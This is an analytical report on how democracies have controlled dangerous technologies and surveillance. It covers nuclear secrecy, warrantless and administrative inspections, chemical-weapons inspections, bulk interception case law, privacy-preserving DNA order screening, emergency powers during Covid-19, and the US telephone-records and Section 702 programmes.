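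Nuclear secrecy also harmed people in less visible ways. Between 1945 and 1947, government-sponsored doctors injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to study how the body absorbs it, nearly all without their informed consent. A 1947 Atomic Energy Commission memo told officials to withhold documents about human experiments that might upset the public or lead to lawsuits. A presidential advisory committee published the full story only in the 1990s. This secrecy protected the commission from embarrassment but did not help keep nuclear weapons from an enemy.

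Automatic secrecy could also restrict the press. In 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although its author said he had used only public sources. Six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, the government dropped the case and the magazine printed the article. Higher courts therefore never decided whether the "born secret" rule was constitutional.

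*The Setting*, an essay in the same journal issue as Relyea's article, concludes that nuclear security is "inherently hostile" to the American tradition of civil liberties. That seems right for the people inside the industry and for some who wrote about it. Everyone else mainly lost access to information, and voters could not judge a programme whose mistakes they were not allowed to know about.

### The garrison state

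The political scientist Harold Lasswell worried about far wider control before the bomb existed. In *The Garrison State* (1941), he described a possible future in which "specialists on violence" replaced businessmen as the most powerful group in society. Aircraft had exposed whole populations to attack, so a government could claim that everybody's work and opinions mattered for defence. It might make labour compulsory, replace elections with plebiscites, and flood the country with propaganda. Lasswell presented this as a likely direction of change and hoped people would resist it.

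The Cold War might have produced such a state in America. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) explains that it didn't because Americans distrusted central power, which led Congress, business and voters to limit taxes, conscription and industrial planning. Congress rejected universal military training, and the armed forces came to buy most of their weapons from private companies. These limits also made nuclear deterrence attractive, because it cost less than matching the size of the Soviet army. Military spending fell from about 14% of GDP in 1953 to about 5% in the late 1970s.

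If Friedberg is right, a total monopoly on one technology may have helped the United States avoid wider control of society. But the monopoly alone would not have been enough, since the Soviet state also owned all its fissile material and still controlled nearly everything else. The difference was that the United States had institutions that could refuse the government's demands.

### Did freedom disappear at the top?

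Friedberg's account covers how much the state could take from society, but not who held power within the state. Ira Glasser, then director of the American Civil Liberties Union, argued in the early 1980s that the modern technocratic state was moving major decisions from democratic institutions to experts.

The political theorist Robert Dahl developed this objection in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He called the alternative to democracy "guardianship", meaning rule by a minority who claim to know best, an idea as old as Plato. He thought citizens had in effect handed nuclear strategy to guardians without ever choosing to. He argued that experts may know what a missile will do, but they have no special competence on the moral question of how many deaths to risk and for what purpose.

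The historian Garry Wills argued in *Bomb Power* (2010) that nuclear weapons transformed the presidency. The Manhattan Project spent enormous sums without the knowledge of most members of Congress, and he sees it as the model for later secret agencies and undeclared operations. In his account, once a president could start a nuclear war within minutes, it seemed natural to give him wide discretion in smaller security matters. Elaine Scarry argues in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014) that nuclear weapons are unconstitutional. A launch bypasses Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war, and needs very few people, whereas a conventional war needs the cooperation of many soldiers, who can refuse.

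The statutes did little to prevent this. As the website President and the Bomb points out, the 1946 Act made the president the mediator between civilian and military authorities but set no rule for using the weapons. From the 1950s the armed forces held nearly all of the weapons and could use them only with presidential authority. Congress had thus regulated in great detail who could own even small amounts of plutonium, but had barely regulated the decision to use nuclear weapons.

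Wills probably gives the bomb too much of the blame. Presidents had already gained power during the Depression and two world wars, and in 1950 Harry Truman sent troops to fight a conventional war in Korea on his own authority. Scarry's case is stronger for a first strike than for a reply to one. Missiles can arrive in about half an hour, which leaves no time for a debate in Congress, but a president considering a first strike could usually ask for its approval. Members of Congress have proposed a law to require this since 2016, but it has not passed.

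Controlling nuclear materials is also different from possessing nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan and Canada guard plutonium or enriched uranium closely and accept inspections, but none of their leaders can order a nuclear strike with a weapon of their own. The concentration of power that Dahl, Wills and Scarry describe therefore comes from having the weapons and keeping them ready to fire. Guarding the materials has mostly meant less privacy for workers, some loss of openness and, occasionally, violations of the rights of someone like Traube.

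### What the case can show about other technologies

No democracy has found ordinary regulation sufficient for nuclear materials, so this case is a clear failure on a strict reading of the report's question. On a looser reading it is largely a success, because the control was mostly lawful, Congress relaxed it in the United States, and it intruded little on most people's lives for half a century.

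How far this result extends to other technologies depends on whether they have a similar chokepoint. Stolen plutonium does not multiply, but a pathogen can be grown from a tiny sample, and anyone with a computer can copy software at almost no cost. Limiting these capabilities to a few people may therefore require control over far more homes and laboratories. Some writers hope that advanced AI chips can serve as a chokepoint, as fissile material does, but that comparison needs separate examination.

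Democracies also kept the control narrow by giving up a dangerous branch of nuclear technology. A 1970s report excerpted in *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection by a Canadian campaign group, said that neither plutonium nor highly enriched uranium was available in the existing commercial fuel cycle, and that the threat would emerge only if industry introduced reprocessing or a different type of reactor. Most countries stayed with ordinary uranium fuel, which turned out to be cheaper. Giving up a dangerous branch of another technology would be much harder if it promised large profits or new medicines.

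Finally, national control of materials did not stop other governments from building weapons. The review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) recounts how proposals after 1945 to put atomic energy under international control failed. It also notes that weapons of mass destruction have nevertheless remained largely unused and in state hands. Domestic controls helped keep them from private groups, but whether states keep refraining from using them depends on deterrence, diplomacy and luck.

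## How can a state inspect private activity and still respect rights?

When a nuclear plant refuses to admit Euratom's inspectors, a judge can order it to let them in. Most businesses don't handle anything as dangerous as plutonium, so a state needs other grounds for inspecting them that a court will accept. American courts have mainly asked who approves a search and how much discretion the inspector has. European courts ask whether the measure as a whole intrudes more than its purpose requires.

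### Warrants without suspicion

On 11 September 1975, a federal safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked whether anyone had complained about his company. Nobody had; the firm had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow then asked for a warrant. The inspector didn't have one, so Barlow kept him out of the area where his employees worked. Congress had allowed such inspections without a warrant, but Barlow relied on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. The dispute reached the Supreme Court as *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978).

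Barlow won by five votes to three. The majority reasoned that the amendment grew partly out of colonial merchants' anger at customs officers who could search anywhere for smuggled goods, so it protects businesses as well as homes. But the judges made the warrant easy to get. In a criminal case, police need probable cause, meaning specific evidence that points to a crime. For a routine inspection, an agency can instead show that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry. This kind of warrant, called an administrative warrant, lets the state inspect people it does not suspect of anything.

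The warrant still limits the inspector. A judge confirms that the law authorises the visit and that the visit follows the plan, which makes it harder for an official to single out a personal enemy or a political opponent. The owner also learns what the inspector may look at. The agency can obtain the warrant without telling the owner, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

The three dissenting judges replied that the Constitution allows no warrant without probable cause, and that routine safety inspections were reasonable without a warrant. They had a point about how little the new warrant requires. If an agency plans to visit every factory in a state, a judge has few grounds to refuse it a warrant. The warrant therefore protects businesses against arbitrary selection much better than against frequent inspection.

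### Closely regulated industries

Some businesses do not get even this protection. In November 1982, five plainclothes police officers entered Joseph Burger's junkyard in Brooklyn and asked for his licence and his record of vehicles. He had neither. They copied down the identification numbers of several vehicles and parts, found on a police computer that some were stolen, and arrested him. New York law allowed the inspection without a warrant, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987) upheld it. The majority reasoned that people who enter a "closely regulated" trade expect less privacy, but it set three conditions for inspecting them without a warrant:

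- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
- The regulation would not work properly if inspectors needed warrants.
- The law itself does the job of a warrant, by telling owners what to expect and limiting inspections in time, place and scope.

It was doubtful that the search of Burger's own junkyard met the last condition, because the record did not show why the officers had picked it that day. The majority also let police use a regulatory inspection to gather evidence for ordinary criminal charges. Justice William Brennan, dissenting in *New York v. Burger*, warned that if junkyards counted as closely regulated, few businesses would fall outside that category.

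The U.S. Supreme Court later drew back in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), refusing to add hotels to the list. The list then had only four industries: firearms dealing, liquor sales, mining and automobile junkyards, according to Constitutional Law Reporter's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel*. Los Angeles police had been able to arrest a hotel owner who would not show them the guest register on the spot. The court ruled, five to four, that the owner must first have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand.

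Courts could still add a new technology to the list of industries that can be inspected without a warrant. The judges in Burger's case repeated an earlier remark that it would be absurd to exempt an industry as dangerous as nuclear power from such inspections merely because it was new. DNA synthesis might qualify by the same reasoning, but the hotel ruling suggests that judges would want proof of a clear and significant risk. Inspections would be more likely to survive in court if the legislature provided for a warrant.

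### An inspection of a chemical plant

Congress did this for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients also go into products such as ink, pesticides and plastics. International inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) therefore visit private plants to check that nobody is making weapons.

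Suppose an American company has declared that it uses 15 tonnes a year of a chemical that can also be an ingredient of mustard gas. For most chemicals in this class, a plant becomes open to inspection above 10 tonnes. Under *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, rules from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the company receives a written notice with the type of inspection, the reason for its selection, the starting time and the inspectors' names.

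The company has four hours to consent. If it doesn't, BIS applies for an administrative warrant. U.S. law requires the government to give the judge all appropriate information the OPCW has provided on why it selected the plant. The judge must issue the warrant promptly if the government's sworn statement covers the necessary points.

When the inspectors arrive, the company briefs them for up to three hours and can raise concerns about confidential information. They then look at the equipment, storage areas and laboratories related to the declared chemical. They may interview staff, take photographs and samples, and read records going back to the start of the previous year. They check that the declared quantities are right, that none of the chemical has gone to a forbidden use, and that the plant is not making chemical weapons agents. BIS officials escort them throughout, and the escort leader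 decides whether a request to see a particular room or file is reasonable. Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors go through their written preliminary findings with the company.

The company usually worries most about its trade secrets. The treaty addresses this through "managed access", which it sets out most fully for short-notice inspections. A site may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, log off computers, and limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals are present. Inspectors can then find that a tank contains no nerve agent without learning how its actual contents are made. They also have a duty of secrecy, and American law forbids them to send samples to a laboratory abroad.

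A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not. Under U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security rules, these inspections can last up to 84 hours. If the owner refuses, U.S. law requires a criminal search warrant, so an American judge would have to agree that the other country's suspicions amount to probable cause. The president may also refuse any inspection on national security grounds. The inspections best suited to finding a hidden factory therefore face the strictest legal conditions.

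### How many inspections, and what did they miss?

Before the Covid pandemic, the OPCW inspected 241 industrial sites a year, out of roughly 5,000 open to inspection. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average plant about once every twenty years, though they visit the most sensitive ones much more often. No state has ever used its right to request a challenge inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has had serious known failures. Libya joined in 2004 but hid part of its mustard gas, which a new government declared after Muammar Gaddafi fell in 2011. Syria declared its arsenal in 2013, but a sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and the OPCW later reported that more than a hundred sites might have been involved in the Syrian programme. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017. The following year, attackers poisoned a former Russian spy in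 Salisbury, England, with a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union.

Respect for companies' rights can hardly explain these failures. Governments were hiding the weapons, and no business in those countries could have delayed an inspection by insisting on an independent judge. Visits to declared plants make it harder to divert chemicals from normal industry, but they are a poor way to find a secret military programme.

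### The proportionality test

European courts put a measure through a series of questions called the proportionality test. A measure that fails at any step is unlawful. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice applied the test to a directive that made telephone and internet companies keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where:

1. Does the measure have a clear basis in law? The directive was published legislation.
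2. Does it pursue a legitimate aim? It did, because the records were for fighting serious crime.
3. Can it help to achieve that aim? The judges accepted that the records could help investigators.
4. Is there a less intrusive way to achieve it? The directive failed here. It covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to crime, it did not require a court or independent body to approve access, and it kept data for between six months and two years without regard to how useful they were.
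5. Does the benefit outweigh the harm to the people affected? A measure can fail at this step even if nothing milder would work. The EU judges dealt with this mostly as part of strict necessity.

The fourth step matters most for the choice between catastrophe and control. A government that wanted everyone to wear Bostrom's freedom tag would have to explain why checking a few laboratories and suppliers would not be enough. But the test depends on evidence about danger, and judges often defer to governments on national security. If a government could show that anyone was able to build a weapon of mass destruction at home, it might pass the fourth step, and the outcome would then depend on the fifth.

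### Bulk interception

The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU and covers 46 countries, faced a harder case after Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that British agencies were intercepting huge volumes of internet traffic. The judges divided this kind of interception into four stages, which Panopticon's *The Grand Chamber, Bulk Interception and a Curate’s Egg* summarises. First, an agency intercepts and briefly keeps whatever passes along selected cables. Second, computers search it using "selectors", such as an email address. Third, analysts read some of the results. Fourth, the agency keeps and uses the final product. The intrusion into private life is relatively light at first and grows at each stage.

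In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk to find unknown threats, without suspecting anyone in particular, if it provides "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must approve the operation at the start, knowing its purpose and the kinds of selectors to be used. Officials must assess necessity and proportionality at every stage under independent supervision, and independent review must be possible afterwards. National law must also define the grounds for interception and limit its duration and the sharing and storage of what is collected.

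The European Court of Human Rights unanimously found that Britain's surveillance regime had violated the right to privacy. The court's press summary, *UK surveillance regime* (2021), lists three defects. A minister had authorised the interception, warrant applications had left out the categories of selectors (search terms), and analysts could search for an identifiable person without prior approval inside the agency. The judges thought well of Britain's oversight commissioner and complaints tribunal, but these did not make up for the defects.

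Critics thought the judges had been too lenient. *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a scholarly commentary on the case, calls the approach "highly permissive". The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) objects that firm minimum safeguards became factors in an overall assessment, so strong safeguards can make up for weak ones. The judgment does allow this in part, since it accepts fairly wide grounds for interception if the other guarantees are strong enough.

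The remedy also has a weakness, because it depends on people suspecting secret surveillance, and few do without a leak. A state need not tell people that it has intercepted their messages, as long as anyone who suspects it can complain to an independent body that can order the agency to stop and to destroy the material. The applicants went to court after Snowden's disclosures and waited almost eight years for the final judgment. By then, Parliament had already replaced the law with one that requires a judge to approve such warrants.

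### Screening DNA orders without reading them

Privacy-preserving verification would limit what the inspector can see. One of the most developed examples is gene synthesis screening. A scientist who needs a piece of DNA sends its sequence, written in the letters A, C, G and T, to a company and receives the physical DNA by post. In 2017, Canadian researchers assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA pieces ordered this way. Many companies therefore compare orders with the sequences of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins, and check who the customer is.

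The comparison creates two secrets. Customers do not want an outside screening service to read their unpublished designs, and the service does not want to publish a catalogue of hazards. SecureDNA, a Swiss foundation, offers a system that protects both. Software at the company cuts the order into short overlapping stretches and converts each stretch x into a number H(x). The system then works roughly as follows:

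1. The software raises the number to a random secret power r and sends H(x)^r to a set of key servers.
2. The servers raise it to their own secret power k and return H(x)^(rk).
3. The software removes r, which leaves H(x)^k, and sends this code to the hazard database.
4. The database already holds H(h)^k for every hazardous stretch h. If x and h are the same, the codes match.

The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody can feasibly work backwards from a power to its exponent. If the encoding didn't use a secret exponent, k, the database's operator could encode every known gene and see which codes matched a customer's order. SecureDNA divides k among several servers so that no single server can encode genes on its own.

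The screener learns only roughly how long the order is and which hazards it matches, if any. The manufacturer still sees the whole order because it has to make the DNA. After a match, a person has to find out whether the customer has a good reason for ordering it, as a vaccine laboratory might.

Orders can escape screening in several ways, none of which encryption prevents. Some companies do not screen, a customer can divide an order among suppliers, and laboratories can buy machines that make DNA on the premises. A sequence may also differ too much from those on the list to be detected. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported that some screening programs had missed toxins redesigned by AI. After an update, the programs caught an average of about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

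The law was also incomplete in both the United States and the EU at the start of 2026. A 2024 US framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not bind other buyers. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Members of both parties have proposed bills to make screening compulsory. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require suppliers to screen orders and customers, but the European Parliament and the member states must agree to it before it can take effect.

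### Can monitoring reveal only violations?

Some researchers hope to extend this idea to monitoring in general. Andrew Trask, Emma Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, define structured transparency as arranging who can learn what, when and for which purpose. A dog that sniffs luggage for explosives is a simple example, because it can reveal a bomb without revealing anything else in the bag. Their framework has five parts, which apply to a DNA order like this:

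| Part | Question for DNA screening |
|---|---|
| Input privacy | Can the screener check the order without reading it? |
| Output privacy | Does the answer give away more than whether there is a match? |
| Input verification | Is this the sequence that the company will really make? |
| Output verification | Did the screener check it against the right list? |
| Flow governance | Who can change the list or the rules? |

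In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) asks whether science will discover "recipes for ruin", his term for dangers like Bostrom's "easy nukes". He thinks it probably will under present institutions. He has raised "provably beneficial surveillance" as one response, but in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* he calls it speculative and expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Bostrom had listed surveillance in 2002 among the technologies that could reduce risk. Nielsen wants liberal societies to strongly prioritize protective technology, but suspects that giving it absolute priority would produce a culture that puts safety above everything else.

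Monitoring that reveals only violations also creates a legal danger. In 1983, the U.S. Supreme Court decided that a drug dog's sniff of luggage at an airport was not a search, largely because it disclosed only whether drugs were present. A government could argue that an encrypted scan of everyone's files is no different and needs no warrant. Better privacy technology might then lead to scans that no judge has approved.

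### Who controls the list?

The most serious objection is that whoever sets the list can add to it. The software compares codes, and it works equally well whether they stand for smallpox genes or banned pamphlets. Encryption makes this worse, because outsiders cannot see what has been added.

Apple ran into this problem in 2021, when it announced a plan to check photographs being uploaded from iPhones to its cloud storage against coded images of child abuse. Apple would have learned nothing about an account until the account had about thirty matches. Security researchers warned that governments would demand that Apple add other images. Apple said it would refuse, and would use only entries supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions. It abandoned the plan in 2022, and the following year one of its executives wrote that scanning for one type of content opens the door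 to bulk surveillance.

Apple's two-jurisdiction rule is still a useful precaution, because no government could add an entry alone. The operator of a list can also publish a code that changes whenever the list does, so that users notice any alteration, and can let independent experts inspect the contents. These measures would not stop a government that changed the law, or several governments acting together, but they would make widening the list slower and more visible.

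The best protection may be to monitor something narrow. The hazard list used to screen DNA orders could grow to include harmless organisms, which would burden biologists, but the screening could never reveal what people say to their friends. A scanner on every phone can be used for almost any purpose by changing the list of what it searches for. The same reasoning would apply to software that checks how companies train AI models.

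### What the cases have in common

Inspection stays limited when inspectors look for something defined in advance, someone independent has approved the search, the state faces limits on what else it may do with the results, and the person inspected can challenge the inspection. The cases meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| | Defined object | Neutral authoriser | Limits on reuse | Remedy |
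|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety inspection | Hazards at a named site | A judge, if the owner refuses | Few, beyond the scope of the warrant | Court challenge, even before entry |
| Junkyard inspection | Vehicles and parts | None | Weak: police may use the evidence for other charges | Court challenge afterwards |
| Chemical plant inspection | Listed chemicals and declared activities | A judge, if the owner refuses | Managed access and secrecy duties | Refusal of consent, then the courts |
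| Bulk interception, as the European judges require | Categories of selectors | An independent body | Rules on use, sharing and deletion | Complaint to a body with binding powers |
| Voluntary DNA screening | Listed sequences | None | Strong against the screener if encrypted, weaker against the manufacturer | Mostly an appeal to the company |

DNA screening is one of the narrowest forms of inspection, but it has hardly any legal safeguards because it developed as a voluntary practice among companies. If governments make it compulsory, they will need to add an independent check on the list of flagged sequences and a way for scientists to contest a refused order. Bulk interception has elaborate legal safeguards, but it covers so much that an independent body may struggle to say what falls outside it.

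## Do democracies give up intrusive powers once they have them?

In the Big Brother Watch case, European judges limited how Britain could intercept communications in bulk but let the practice continue. Such safeguards can make a power less harmful without ending it. Intrusive control is supposed to be open to repeal as well as challenge, so it matters whether democracies repeal it.

### The ratchet claim

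The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known reason for doubt in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of American government. He divided each crisis into five stages. Government grows at its normal rate, expands suddenly when a war or depression begins, stays large while the crisis lasts, shrinks afterwards, and then resumes its normal growth. The shrinking is real but incomplete, so government remains larger than it would have been without the crisis. If S is an index of the scope of government, S₀ is its value when the crisis begins and g is its normal growth rate, the claim is that for an indefinitely long time after the crisis:

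S(t) > S₀ × e^(gt)

Suppose the index starts at 100 and normally grows by 2% a year. Without a crisis, it would reach about 122 after ten years. If it is at 115 after a ten-year crisis, the government has grown, but there has been no ratchet. An index of 130 would show a ratchet, provided that the gap between the index and its normal trend does not close later.

Higgs cared more about the scope of the state's authority than about its budget. A government takes on a new power when it drafts soldiers, but not when it spends more to hire them at market wages. He thought governments in a crisis prefer measures like the draft because voters notice taxes more easily than hidden costs. After the crisis, new agencies and legal precedents survive. More importantly, in his view, people who have lived under the wider powers come to see them as normal. A repealed power could therefore return more easily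 in the next crisis, and each crisis could move a country closer to the despotic side of Acemoglu and Robinson's narrow corridor.

The ratchet theory would be weakened if a government returned to its old path after a crisis, or if government grew as much in countries that had no crisis. In a 2014 debate on the economics website Econlib, Tyler Cowen suggested Sweden as a counterexample, since it built a large state without fighting in either world war. His opponent replied that Sweden had still felt both crises, that its growth trend changed in the 1930s, and that it cut back only partly after 1945. The reply is fair, but if a neutral country's wartime troubles count as a crisis, it is hard to find any country without one.

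Hall and Yonk (2025), in *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect*, introduce articles that extend the idea, and they note that Higgs's framework includes constraints on government as well as crisis and ideology. The cases below can show whether a particular power lapsed, shrank, or became part of ordinary law, but they cannot settle a claim about government as a whole.

### Emergency powers during Covid-19

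The pandemic reached nearly every country at about the same time, which makes comparison easier. International IDEA's *Pandemic states of emergency* (2022) counted as many as 93 states of emergency in March 2020 and an average of 51 after 1 July that year. Some countries ended their first emergency in mid-2020 and declared a second within months. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *This Time is Different?* (2022) found that many governments relied on executive decrees instead of states of emergency, so these counts miss some of the powers that governments used.

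The V-Dem Institute, a research group in Gothenburg that measures democracy, tracked whether these measures violated democratic standards for emergencies. The seven types of violation were discrimination, suspension of rights that no emergency can override, abusive enforcement, missing time limits, limits on the legislature, official disinformation, and restrictions on the media. Researchers gave each country 0 to 3 points for each type, then rescaled the total to run from 0 to 1 (V-Dem Institute, 2020). Restricting movement was not in itself a violation, so a strict lockdown could score zero if it was lawful, temporary and evenly enforced.

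*An Update on Pandemic Backsliding* (Edgell, Grahn and colleagues, 2020) reported that four months into the pandemic, most democracies had committed no violations or only minor ones. V-Dem's annual democracy report for 2020 counted nine democracies with major violations and 23 with moderate ones, together about a third of the world's democracies. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021), which covered 144 countries, found that violations declined after the early part of the pandemic. The decline is evidence against a strong ratchet effect, but a year or so of data cannot show how governments will use the precedent in the next crisis.

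Emergencies can also be judged against the country's own constitution. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, classed 115 of 853 emergency declarations (about 13%) as unlawful and found that autocracies were more likely than democracies to break the rules. During the pandemic, this pattern reversed. According to *Covid and the Constitution* (2026), unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and a stronger rule of law was associated with a higher risk of them.

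This does not necessarily mean that democracies behaved worse than autocracies, because a government with few legal limits can do as it likes without breaking the law. In August 2020, New Zealand's High Court ruled that the order to stay at home had been unlawful for the first nine days of the lockdown because the government had not yet given it a proper legal basis, although the judges thought the restriction itself was justified. A country with weaker courts might never have established that its government had acted unlawfully.

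Democracies gave up most of the pandemic powers that affected daily life, and had lifted nearly all their lockdowns, curfews and vaccine passes by 2023. Britain's Coronavirus Act, for example, gave most of its temporary powers a two-year limit, and the remaining ones expired in March 2022. In Hungary, which V-Dem no longer classed as a democracy, the government ended its pandemic emergency in 2022 but immediately declared another over the war in Ukraine so it could keep ruling by decree. *Pandemic and Constitutional Degradation, a 'Long Covid' Effect* (La Placa, 2025) is about this kind of lasting damage to constitutional balance.

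Emergency powers can outlast an emergency even in an established democracy, as they did in France. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency and extended it six times. The emergency ended in 2017, but only because a new law had put milder versions of several of its powers, such as house searches and limits on a suspect's movements, into ordinary law. The new law gave judges a larger role in the searches. Parliament set an expiry date for the most controversial measures, later postponed it, and made the measures permanent in 2021.

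There is no sign that censoring the press or sidelining parliament saved lives during the pandemic, which might have been a defence of such violations. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) found no relationship in 2020 between a country's violations and its reported deaths from Covid-19. However, governments that silence journalists may also hide deaths, and a severe outbreak may itself provoke harsher measures. The finding is also little evidence about whether lockdowns worked, since a lawful lockdown did not count as a violation. Strict rules may have helped in some places. New Zealand combined strict border controls with very few deaths in 2020, while Sweden relied more on advice and had many more deaths that year than its Nordic neighbours.

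### The telephone records programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk on the president's authority. From 2006, it did so under orders from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears government requests in secret. The records covered nearly all calls on certain networks and showed the numbers, time and duration, but not what people said. An analyst could start from a suspect's number and retrieve its contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every phone had 50 contacts and none overlapped, these three steps would reach more than 125,000 phones.

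The public learned of this in June 2013 from Edward Snowden's leaks. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with members from both parties and access to classified files, reviewed the programme in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). The board could not identify a single case in which the programme had made a "concrete difference" to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The programme mostly duplicated the FBI's own work. The board found no deliberate abuse, but a majority concluded that the law did not authorise the programme and that it should end. Two of the five members wanted to keep it until the government had an adequate replacement.

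The programme was subject to an expiry date and court review, but for years neither stopped it. Congress twice postponed the expiry of Section 215, the Patriot Act provision the government relied on, although a natural reading of the text did not reveal that it allowed bulk collection. The court renewed its orders about every 90 days after hearing only the government's side. Until late August 2013, almost three months after the leak, no judge had written an opinion explaining why Section 215 permitted the programme.

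Congress banned the programme two years after it became public. The USA Freedom Act of June 2015 left the records with the phone companies and let the NSA request those within two steps of a number that the court had approved. Even under this narrower power, 14 court orders in 2018 produced more than 434 million records involving 19 million phone numbers, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Records Program* (2020). In four years, the records contributed to 15 intelligence reports. Only two of these gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of the two led to a new investigation.

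The companies' data also contained errors that made the NSA collect records it should not have received. The agency suspended the programme in early 2019 and deleted the records, and the legal authority expired in March 2020. The government therefore gave up the power completely, but this took almost seven years from the leak, and by the end the agency itself no longer thought the programme was worth the trouble. The case is weaker evidence that a democracy will give up a power its officials find useful.

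### Section 702 in late 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is a harder test, because officials value it highly. Congress passed it in 2008, partly to legalise a wiretapping programme that had begun soon after the September 2001 attacks. It lets agencies collect the emails, calls and messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. There are nearly 350,000 targets, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that, according to the government, more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under Section 702. The agencies also collect targets' communications with Americans, and the FBI can later search these for an American's name without a warrant.

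Congress renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2026, it extended the law for only ten days and then 45, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, because members could not agree on privacy protections. The House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, but the Senate refused to take it up. The law's expiry clause repealed it on 12 June 2026.

Collection continued, however. In March 2026 the court had approved the surveillance for a year, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that such approvals remain valid for their full term. After that, the government would generally have to persuade the court that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Two senior Republican senators had already asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

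By late November, the dispute was over when and how to bring the law back. Mother Jones' *Privacy advocates push Dems to do something about warrantless surveillance* (2026) reported that Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, and several senior officials wanted to renew it before the new Democratic majority arrived in January, since that majority was likely to demand warrants. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, Senator Mark Warner thought the law could be renewed in 2026 only by attaching the renewal to a larger bill. More than two dozen groups objected because this would avoid a separate vote on warrants, in a letter described in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*. The existing approval runs until 17 March 2027. The director of national intelligence testified that the lapse had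 not substantially reduced collection.

The expiry date thus gave opponents bargaining power, but it had not yet ended any surveillance. Some of the facts opponents needed were also still secret. The FBI says that more than 99% of its searches follow the rules. Critics quoted in Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* point to an unpublished ruling, which reportedly found that agencies had used filters to look up Americans without logging these lookups as searches. If so, the FBI's figure would leave out these lookups. Agencies can also buy personal data from brokers without a warrant, so repealing a surveillance power may only lead them to buy more data.

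### Do people behave differently when they know?

The board expected the phone programme to discourage journalists' sources and campaigners, but did not measure this. Jonathon Penney looked for such an effect on Wikipedia in *Chilling Effects* (2016). He selected 48 English-language articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as "car bomb", from keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He compared their monthly views before and after June 2013, over 32 months in total. Views had been rising, but fell abruptly by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on which articles he included, and then continued to decline. Groups of less sensitive articles did not show the same pattern.

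The study has no true control group, because the news reached everyone at once. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with events, and the Boston Marathon bombing took place two months before the leak. The data do not show which country readers were in or why they stayed away. The study is still reasonable evidence that some people avoided lawful reading. The NSA had been collecting phone records for almost 12 years by then, so any fall in reading in June 2013 was a response to the news, not to the collection. Publicity seems to have both caused the chilling effect and made the repeal possible.

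### Banks that report on their customers

Democracies have kept one form of intrusive monitoring for over half a century with fairly little protest. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 led to a rule that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Banks must also report suspicious activity, and they are forbidden to tell the customer. In the 2023 fiscal year, American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and more than 20 million cash reports. Customers have little recourse in court, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that the Fourth Amendment does not protect the records a bank holds about them.

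This monitoring has sometimes expanded without a crisis. The government left the $10,000 threshold unchanged for more than fifty years while prices rose more than sevenfold, so the rule came to cover much smaller sums in real terms without a vote to extend it. Other countries adopted similar duties. Since 1989, an intergovernmental body called the Financial Action Task Force has set standards and published lists of countries that fall short. A government that abolished its rules could make it harder for its banks to deal with foreign ones.

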